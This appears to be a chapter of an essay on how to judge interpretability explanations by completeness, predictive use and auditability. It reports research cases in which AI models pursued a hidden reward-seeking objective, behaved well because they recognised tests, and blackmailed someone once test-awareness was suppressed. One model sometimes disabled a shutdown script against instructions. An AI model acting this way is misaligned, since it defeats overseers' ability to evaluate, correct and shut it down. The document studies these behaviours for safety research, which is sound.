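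That is an extrapolation, but two further results suggest that the stubborn part of the error is something other than undiscovered features. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this part, the reconstructions were worse and the features harder to interpret than when they trained them on the rest of the error. Leaving out the stubborn part also worsened the network's predictions, in proportion to the size of that part.

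### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

Asking what share of a model's features we have found assumes there is a definite list to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this assumption with eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2. The table's last column shows how much of the network's ability to predict text remains when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the layer's real activity. On this scale, replacing the activity with its average gives 0%.

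| Features in the dictionary | Reconstruction error | Predictive ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

Inserting features from the dictionary of 1,536 into the one of 768, one at a time, showed what the larger dictionary had gained. Features that closely resembled an existing one tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the same information then counted twice. The 657 features without a close match, 43% of the larger dictionary, tended to improve it. They included one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information altogether. Dictionaries of the same size agreed much better, with close matches for 94% of their features.

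Larger dictionaries also merge features from smaller ones, so they are not just the same list with more entries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only "blue square". Training favours the larger dictionary because it penalises using many features at once, even though "blue square" adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

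Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into simpler features, including ones for science, famous people and Germany. A language model given only the descriptions of the simpler features picked the right original from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete too.

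One study concludes that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommends choosing the size to suit the task. The study covered only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and it leaves open whether another method could find a definitive list. Until a method does, the claim "we have found 90% of the features" has no fixed meaning, because the total depends on the dictionary.

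### What an omission costs in a proof

Compact proofs can measure what an explanation omits without a list of the true parts. They turn the explanation into a guarantee of the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head, which gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

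There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves the network's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip most of this checking. For example, if the network is right on a set of simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on a more varied input made from the same numbers. Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, such as the claim that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

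| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% | About 1 billion |
| Use part of the explanation | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Use nearly all of it | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |

A longer proof therefore gives a tighter guarantee. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 weakens the guarantee by a further 25 points.

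The guarantee falls because the proof must assume that each part the explanation omits takes the most harmful value it could have, whereas mean ablation uses an average. So a guarantee of 70% doesn't mean that the explanation is 70% complete. Small errors in several parts of the network may cancel in practice, but unless the researcher can show that they do, the proof must assume that they add up. In one version, this assumption reduced the guarantee to about 0.0003% for networks that are almost always right. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

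*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any causal explanation of a network's internal workings. By this measure, one explanation is better than another if it gives a tighter guarantee for the same amount of computation, or the same guarantee for less. An explanation therefore scores worse if it omits something important or includes needless detail. The method requires a precise definition of a correct output, which exists for a task like finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving a helpful reply as a chatbot. The proofs so far also concern very small networks.

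### A pass mark or a quantity to report

Additive completeness is already used as a pass-or-fail test, but every SHAP or Integrated Gradients explanation passes it by construction, so it cannot separate good explanations from bad ones. A circuit can be proved incomplete by finding one damaging set of parts, but testing enough sets to prove it complete would take too much computation. Reporting the largest gap found and the search method used is therefore more informative than a pass or fail. For the GPT-2 circuit, the report would give a gap of 3.09 out of 3.56, found by greedy search.

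A percentage for a whole model should also be reported with its denominator, because the same autoencoder can score 99.96% or 67% depending on the denominator used. Requiring 100% would bring back the length limits that Suzuki and Wang derived.

A pass mark makes more sense when the claim is that nothing else is involved. If a developer says that a model can no longer do something, or a lender says that postcodes have no influence on its decisions, a single route that the explanation missed makes the claim false. A pass mark can also work when a proof covers every input. A buyer who required a guarantee of 95% accuracy could accept the second proof in the table and reject the third, although both describe the same networks.

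For other claims, whether an omission matters depends on what someone uses the explanation for. An account of how GPT-2 normally chooses a name can leave out the backup heads, because they don't normally supply the answer. An engineer who wants to stop the model from choosing names correctly can't ignore them, because removing the three name movers leaves 95% of the logit difference intact.

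## Predictive use and practical benefit

An engineer who wants to stop GPT-2 from choosing names correctly can judge a circuit diagram by whether it helps her do so. This is the standard of predictive use. An explanation meets it if someone who has the explanation predicts, changes or corrects the network better than someone who doesn't. As a quantity,

benefit = (result with the explanation) − (result without it),

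where both people have the same task, the same time and the same access to the network.

A test of whether an explanation helps people predict a network's decisions should compare it with the best alternative that takes similar effort. Suppose loan officers try to guess a network's decisions on 100 new files, and get 70 right unaided and 82 after reading an explanation. If other officers spend the same time reading 50 past decisions and get 85 right, the explanation has no advantage for this purpose. The best alternative depends on the task.

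| Task | Measure | Fair baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Predict outputs on new inputs | Share of correct predictions | Past examples, or a simple classifier trained on them |
| Change the behaviour | Size of the intended change, and damage to everything else | A written instruction, or further training |
| Find a flaw | Whether the searcher finds it, and how fast | Questioning the model, or searching its training data |

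A baseline can also have an unfair advantage over the explanation. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples may have information that the explanation's author never had, so the fairest comparison gives the same labels to both.

### Steering by label

If a sparse-autoencoder feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" represents the bridge, strengthening that feature in a model's activations should make the model write about the bridge. Changing a model's behaviour in this way is called steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering in *AxBench* at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from labels that an automatic pipeline had already given to autoencoder features, which should have favoured the autoencoders.

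Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a passage. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. To make the test harder, some of the passages without the concept used a related word in another sense.

To test steering, the researchers intervened on the model while it answered everyday instructions. A second language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A single zero makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "bridge" over and over.

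| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (telling the model what to do) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
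| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Much of the poor detection came from the feature labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and used 144 labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder often had a suitable feature, but choosing by label picked a different one. The features chosen from examples still did only slightly better than a classifier that counted words.

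The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A direction that correlates with a concept is enough for detection, but it can't be used for steering unless the later layers respond to it. An explanation can therefore be adequate for prediction but not for control.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated autoencoders. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each forum, they kept up to 50 feature-tag pairs in which the feature was active mainly on posts with that tag. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. A random sample of features with their original labels did about as badly as autoencoders had in AxBench.

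This shows that a careful search can find features that work, but not that autoencoders can steer towards any concept someone asks for, because the method chose which concepts to keep. Jørgensen and Hansen also think prompting may be an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow instructions. The comparison is fair for someone who only wants a poem about baseball. But a successful steering experiment also gives some evidence that a feature's label is true, which a prompt can't provide.

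### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task on which they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples to recognise prompts with harmful intent, then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with tricks absent from the training examples. Some of these prompts were harmful requests inside a jailbreak, a wording meant to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

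A linear probe that used all the activity at one layer had an AUROC of about 0.999 under the new conditions. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe under the new conditions. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

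The omissions discussed in the previous section were part of the problem. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activity, the AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 under the new conditions. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap between autoencoder probes and linear probes.

Marks, an interpretability researcher who debated the results with the team, thinks the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. That may be false, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better classifier. He would prefer a test in which a person reads the labels and decides which features the classifier may use. Predictive use is defined by comparing people with and without an explanation, so his test would match the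 definition more closely than the main experiment, in which nobody had to understand the features.

Reading the feature labels did help at one point. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a question-mark feature, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts, so the published comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoder contributed.

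Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could spot such accidents about as well as autoencoders could. They also found that adding autoencoder probes to a set of other classifiers gave no consistent gain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

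### Searching for a hidden objective

Testing whether an explanation helps someone find a flaw requires a flaw that the tester knows about and the searcher does not, as in an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high ratings from the automatic scorers used in training, even where the scorers were known to make mistakes. Four teams who did not know this then looked for worrying behaviour and its causes. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

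The successful teams used sparse autoencoders among other techniques, but the game can't show how much the autoencoders contributed. The losing team had neither the weights nor the training data, which included documents describing the scorers' mistakes. Marks has since acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He concludes that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had thought. An auditor could not rely on such a search if no document described the objective the model had acquired.

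In a real audit, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, which was suspicious. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

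The one-sentence explanation "it behaves well because it notices the test" led to a successful prediction about an intervention. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction they subtracted, and sparse autoencoders did not do better. The result could still have another explanation, because subtracting a direction can disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests. Subtracting the chosen direction led the model to blackmail someone, whereas subtracting several others stopped it from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead to blackmail. Subtracting random directions of the same strength is a natural control for general disturbance, though it can't establish how the model would behave in real use.

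### The pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind published its account of this case on 30 November 2025 as part of an argument for changing how the field measures progress. Nanda (2025) presented the argument the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. It would instead choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests, and then a proxy task, a measurable version of that goal on a current model. Researchers would try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't involve examining the network's internals.

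The Google DeepMind team's main evidence is its own history. It spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders at a given level of sparsity. The measure was precise and many researchers accepted it, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. The team reports that it learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent. It now wants researchers to judge even attempts at complete reverse-engineering by their results on tasks.

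In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the text in which it worked through the task, and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They predicted that it would comply if the prompt gave shutdown priority over the problems, and it always did.

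This explanation of the behaviour in that setting is adequate by the standard of predictive use, although it doesn't identify any internal part of the model. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also has some tendency to avoid shutdown that an explicit order of priority in the prompt overrides. Ruling that out would require testing prompts that give no such order.

The main danger, as the programme's researchers recognise, is that people who optimise for a proxy may end up with something that works only on the proxy. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without saying so. In the Sonnet audit, researchers could reasonably look for a direction that suppressed awareness of the test, but choosing whichever direction produced the most misaligned behaviour would have made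 the resulting figure meaningless.

Critics object to the programme itself. One commenter in the online discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work this way. The commenter also thought that much of AI safety research had settled for small improvements and lost sight of a fundamental understanding of intelligence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the case for judging interpretability by such proxy tasks "quietly broken".

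Others replied in the discussion that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that these can reduce the risks from AI substantially without a complete theory. Newton and Darwin are also a selective sample, since few people remember the curious researchers whose work led nowhere. The programme does allow open-ended exploration for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, if researchers then test their findings on an objective task. The Anthropic team behind the Sonnet result finds such tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide during research. The remaining disagreement is about how long to wait for a test, and two weeks would have been too short for many discoveries.

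### Three hard cases

A network that predicts every output of another network is not an explanation of it in the sense used here, because it isn't a simpler account in words, formulas or diagrams. If prediction were all that mattered, such a copy would be a perfect explanation even if no one understood it. The copy adds nothing to the baseline for someone who can run the original, since they can already find out what it does with any input. But if the original is secret or takes a lot of computation to run, a copy that needs much less computation could be very useful.

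A practical test of an explanation is whether a person can use it to make predictions herself. A loan officer who understands "it refuses when the debt ratio exceeds 40%" can apply the rule by hand, but one who has only the copy can't predict anything without a computer. The linear probe for harmful intent has a similar limitation. It works extremely well, but it gives its user a score without a reason. Marks therefore treats a probe used only as a classifier as a baseline for interpretability rather than an example of it.

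A false explanation can also predict well until conditions change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data contains only sentences in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The model translates into Spanish, where the doctor must be given a gender, and one neuron determines whether it chooses the masculine form. "The neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" predict the same activity on every sentence like those in training, but only the first explanation means that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish the two explanations.

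The paper also cites a real case in which Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the same model with different kinds of text. A "refusal" feature they found in chats did not carry over to ordinary web pages. Anyone claiming predictive use therefore has to state the test conditions. Fewer false explanations pass when the conditions are more varied and include more interventions inside the network. A demanding test of predictive use thus comes close to a test of faithfulness, but no finite set of tests can exclude every false explanation.

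Conversely, an explanation can describe a network's true mechanism without helping anyone predict its outputs. Research on networks that compose permutations found structure in the weights that two earlier accounts had missed. But anyone can predict the output of an accurate network of this kind by composing the permutations directly, so the explanation has no benefit for that purpose. It does help predict what should happen if a researcher damages some of the internal vectors, which knowledge of the task alone does not.

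Predictive use and practical benefit therefore have to be judged separately. The reshuffling account makes new, testable predictions, even though no one needs that network changed. Under the pragmatic programme, such predictions count as a test of understanding only when what is understood bears on a goal that matters. Whether to value an account with no such use depends on one's purposes, and further experiments on the network would not settle it.

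### Is interpretability only a means?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan gave an early and general version of the pragmatic view in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or the absence of discrimination. Those aims can often be achieved in other ways. For example, a lender worried about discrimination can compare how the network treats otherwise similar applicants from different groups. Krishnan thinks that people who treat interpretability as the goal, rather than as one possible means, overlook the alternatives.

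The 2025 experiments support her on several points. Prompting was the best way to steer a model, a linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, and researchers explained the shutdown case simply by reading the model's own text. In each case, researchers achieved their stated aim without a detailed account of the network's mechanism.

The best reply is that understanding the mechanism could point to weaknesses before anyone has a criterion for them, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues. By contrast, a lender can test for discrimination by postcode only after thinking of postcodes. The question-mark feature is a small example of such a weakness, because Smith and colleagues were not looking for it, but it supports the reply only weakly, because simpler methods can find the same kind of flaw.

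Marks estimates that unanticipated problems account for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He puts more weight on failures that people can describe but can't isolate with data. Suppose one model's answers reflect its beliefs, and another's match what people will think is correct. The two may give identical answers wherever people can check them, in which case no set of checked examples would separate the models. Someone who could see which mechanism produced the answers might be able to tell them apart.

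Another researcher in the same discussion doubted that this would happen often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The evidence so far is mixed. Marks and colleagues used labelled features to make a classifier of professions ignore gender, without any data labelled by gender. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident about harder ones, but he still thinks the argument is sound.

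Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest where people can say what they want and test for it directly. The reply is harder to test, since an experiment needs a failure that the experimenter knows about. Auditing games come closest to testing it, because the searchers don't know what they are looking for, but whoever planted the flaw still had to think of it first.

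## Auditability by people other than the author

Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the author can check an explanation and contest it. Checking means repeating the author's tests and trying new ones. Contesting also requires a claim definite enough to be wrong. For example, a lender may be right that postcodes don't influence its decisions, but an applicant has little reason to believe it unless someone outside the lender can test the claim.

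An explanation can be true or auditable without being both. If the lender keeps its network and files secret, its statement about postcodes may be correct, but nobody outside can check. Suppose another lender publishes its network with the explanation "it refuses whenever the debt ratio exceeds 40%". Anyone can run the network, and a single approval at 45% would refute the explanation. Auditability is no substitute for faithfulness, but it lets other people discover when an explanation is unfaithful. The dispute over networks that compose reshufflings eased only because later researchers could examine the same kind of network themselves.

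### What an auditor needs

The table lists six things an auditor needs, with example entries for the claim that a circuit in GPT-2 picks the right name in a sentence.

| Needed | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | These 26 heads are enough to pick the right name in sentences of this form | The author can reinterpret the claim after a failed test |
| The data | The test sentences and the altered sentences that supply replacement activity | Nobody can tell whether the author chose easy cases |
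| The code | The scripts for ablation and scoring, with random seeds | A different order of averaging gives a different score |
| Access to the model | The same weights, with permission to change activations | The auditor can test only outputs |
| Stated assumptions | Patching opens no dormant pathway | The auditor has to guess which experiment would undermine the argument |
| Conditions of failure | The claim is wrong if the circuit scores below 80% on new sentences | The author can fit the claim to almost any result |

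An auditor who has the data, the code and the model can repeat the experiment. If she also knows the assumptions and the conditions under which the claim would fail, she can argue that the experiment doesn't support the claim, even if she gets exactly the same results.

### The audit of a patching claim

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Michael Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study in which clinicians use a language model to flag possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. Researchers report that activation patching has located the components that do the reasoning. If clinical guidelines change, for example on unusual symptoms in women or diabetics, a hospital's developers could use this result to retrain only those components.

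The researchers took descriptions that the model labels urgent and replaced the key symptoms with harmless ones. They then ran the model on each altered description, copied in one component's activity from the original run, and measured how far this restored the urgent label.

1. They define the behaviour. The model must label a description urgent when it contains symptoms such as chest pressure and pain radiating down the arm.
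2. They collect the exact model version, code, random seeds and test set, so that a different result can't come from a different setup.
3. They read a sample of the descriptions. The alterations change the medical meaning but leave natural, grammatical text.
4. They confirm that the model labels the altered descriptions urgent less often. Otherwise there would be nothing for a patch to restore.
5. They retrace the search from whole layers down to single heads and word positions, and find the effects where the researchers reported them.
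6. They record the scores for the original, altered and patched runs.
7. They repeat the main results with new seeds and equivalent descriptions, and get effects of similar size.
8. They check the measure, and here the study fails.

The researchers had measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose that on an altered description the model gives "urgent" 20%, "not urgent" 20% and all other words 60%, and that a patch raises both labels to 35%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by 15 points, but the two labels are still equally likely, so the logit difference is still zero. When the auditors recalculate with the logit difference, several components that had looked important have a negligible or negative effect. They reject the central claim and ask the researchers to repeat the study with a better measure, chosen in advance.

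The false claim had survived replication, so an auditor who only reran the code would have approved it. The verdict also depends on the exact wording of the claim. Logit difference is the right measure for a claim about which components determine whether the model answers "urgent" or "not urgent", but not for a claim about whether it gives either label at all.

Real audits are often less conclusive. Lan and colleagues mention a researcher who retested the GPT-2 name circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activity between inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the figures.

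### Reviewing that continues after publication

That result appeared in a comment under a forum post. Much of what researchers know about the reliability of published work is similarly scattered across comments, social-media threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers rarely find it. Lan and colleagues propose collecting it on a shared platform for continuous review, to complement peer review. Researchers could post replications, negative results, unfinished experiments or an objection to a single figure at any time. Because checking someone else's figure currently does little for a researcher's career, the platform would record who contributed what.

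Guidelines would come out of these discussions. If several reviewers found that one test kept exposing bad circuits, someone could propose a rule to use it, and others could post evidence for or against. A professional auditor could later read the whole argument as well as the rule. A precedent from biology is MIAME, a 2001 standard for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. It sets the minimum that researchers must report so that others can interpret and reproduce their results.

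Lan and colleagues also want the platform to link each claim to exactly what it depends on, which may be one plot or one assumption in a paper. A citation usually points to the whole paper. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would mark down every claim that relies on it and alert the people who follow those claims. For instance, the claim "this feature is one of the model's basic units" relies on the assumption that sparse autoencoders find such units. The discovery that features change with the size of the dictionary would have cast doubt on every claim of that kind at once.

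The software could use probabilistic soft logic to give a claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Language models would extract the evidence from papers, and people would check their work. The scores would be only suggestions, because they depend on which links someone has drawn and how much weight each link carries. Researchers who disagreed about the links could keep rival versions.

The first draft of the guidelines is a set of known pitfalls, each with a check. The table gives a selection.

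| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion | An explanation looks right but fails on broader data | Test it on held-out and altered inputs |
| Cherry-picking | Researchers show only favourable cases | Use random or complete samples and report failures |
| Missing sanity check | The method works equally well on an untrained network | Repeat it with random weights or scrambled labels |
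| Correlation taken for cause | A probe finds information that the network may not use | Follow up with an intervention |
| Choice of altered prompt | Other alterations point to other components | Use several sets of prompts |
| Feature absorption | A feature stays silent on some cases of its concept because a more specific feature covers them | Count the cases it misses and test them by intervention |
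| Unstable features | Autoencoders with different random starts find different features | Train several and compare |
| Backup pathways | Other parts take over after an ablation | Ablate several parts in combination |
| Human projection | A story that appeals to people doesn't match the computation | Describe operations and effects instead |

Experienced researchers know most of these checks, and several earlier disputes, such as the one over GPT-2's backup heads, were each mainly about one of them. But the checks are very general. "Use several sets of prompts" doesn't specify how many, or how much variation in the results is acceptable. Lan and colleagues expect the community to work out more detailed versions.

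They also answer five objections. One is that practical success is enough, to which they reply that "it steers well" still needs a definition and a benchmark that resembles real use. Two others are that standards would restrict creative work and that some judgements vary too much from case to case for any general rule. They answer both by keeping the guidelines minimal and not imposing exact thresholds. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but it leaves the threshold, the last part of an adequacy standard, unspecified.

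The remaining objections are that the field is too young for standards and that its methods change too fast. Lan and colleagues answer that early drafts would expose disagreements, and that general techniques such as patching and steering will remain in use. Their answer is convincing for rules about reporting, because publishing code and seeds is useful however networks turn out to work. It is less convincing for rules about content, since requiring every explanation to use sparse-autoencoder features would have committed researchers to units that may not be the right ones. The platform also still lacks the active users it needs.

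### Validation is not identification

An auditor who has the data, code and model may still not know what the author assumed. In *Position*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu looked for such assumptions in ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them and four stated none. None included a test that could have falsified its causal claim, although three partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were. Only two clearly distinguished good scores from the assumptions behind a causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

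Lin and Liu sum up the problem as "validation is not identification". A validation score measures what changed when the researcher intervened, while identification is the argument that the change supports the proposed mechanism over the alternatives. In the three-unit copying network, patching the sum of two units passed validation, but identification failed because the patch had activated a dormant pathway.

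Results from other methods can also fit more than one explanation. If strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature makes a model write about the bridge, the feature affects the output, but it may be a blend of simpler features. If ablating a neuron changes nothing, the concept being studied may be spread over many neurons rather than absent.

Two people then independently coded 30 papers. They often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions partly or not at all, and gave the same answer for only 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for luck:

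κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement, so κ is (0.57 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or 0.26. Lin and Liu read the disagreement as further evidence that papers don't state their assumptions recognisably. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that the coders had too little information.

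The two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Neither recorded a section on identification assumptions in any of the 30 papers, but abstracts seldom list a paper's sections, so this result cannot establish that the papers lacked one. The coders also counted how many papers offered a validation score in place of an identification argument. Resolving every disagreement in the papers' favour gave 19, and resolving every one against them gave 26.

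The evidence from the first ten papers is better because it includes searches of the main texts. But Lin and Liu chose those papers by hand, and one person coded them. They published the evidence behind each code, so anyone can contest a judgement.

Their remedy is a disclosure rule for papers that make causal claims.

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
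3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show what happens if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

For the GPT-2 name circuit, the rule would require Wang and colleagues to state that they assume the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu criticise them for never engaging with the problem of parallel pathways, which is unfair because Makelov and colleagues raised it a year after the circuit was published. But a numbered list of assumptions in 2022 might have prompted someone to test the one about parallel pathways sooner.

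The rule follows a practice in econometrics, where researchers still disagree about causes but state their assumptions explicitly so that others can dispute them. Papers that avoid causal language are exempt. This is a loophole, because an author could write that a circuit "is associated with" a behaviour and still let readers infer that the circuit causes the behaviour.

### Passing a checklist without being right

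A study can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be wrong, and the completed checklist may make readers more confident than the evidence justifies. The automated tool that Lan and colleagues built for claims about minimal circuits has this weakness. It uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains clear evidence for each criterion, but it doesn't load the network or repeat any experiment. An author who wrote that the circuit was stable across ten random seeds might pass even if it wasn't. Authors could similarly abuse disclosure rules by pasting the same list of assumptions into every paper.

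Lan and colleagues reply that passing should count as one piece of evidence among several and never as proof. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish serious assumptions and tests from routine wording. Both replies ask readers to use judgement, but the people most likely to rely on a pass, such as a hospital manager choosing a diagnostic model, can't judge the details.

A better safeguard is to prefer items that someone other than the author has to carry out, such as "an outside team reproduced the effect on inputs the author had never seen." An author can't meet that requirement by adding a paragraph. Such a requirement still wouldn't have caught the error in the heart-attack study, because the study's effects did reproduce, and somebody had to ask whether the researchers had measured the right thing.

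### Access to commercial models

Anyone can download GPT-2 and repeat an ablation. The developers of many leading commercial models keep the weights secret, so they decide what outsiders can check. Someone who can only send questions and read answers can test what an explanation predicts about outputs, but checking a circuit requires the weights or some way to read and change activations. Checking a claim about why training produced a behaviour may also require the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In the auditing game, the only team that failed to find the hidden objective was the one without the weights and training data.

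This limits what a reader can check in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Someone who doubts Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, can't repeat it with random directions. A customer could confirm at most that the model sometimes remarks that it is being tested. The Machine Herald (2026), a weak source because a language model writes its articles, reports that Anthropic attributed low deception rates in its evaluations partly to awareness of being tested. This admission is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's interest, but outsiders can't verify it.

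Invited reviewers can see evidence that the public can't. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. Readers of such reviews still have to trust evidence they can't see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report of February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and included only summaries of the results.

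### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

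Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the September promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. The access excludes the model's architecture, however. A circuit diagram names particular layers and components, so METR would struggle to check one without knowing how the model is built.

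In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. They may read raw chains of thought, but Transluce says they won't have employee-level access. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may request redactions. However, Transluce will list the access it requested but didn't get and explain how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know what outsiders haven't checked.

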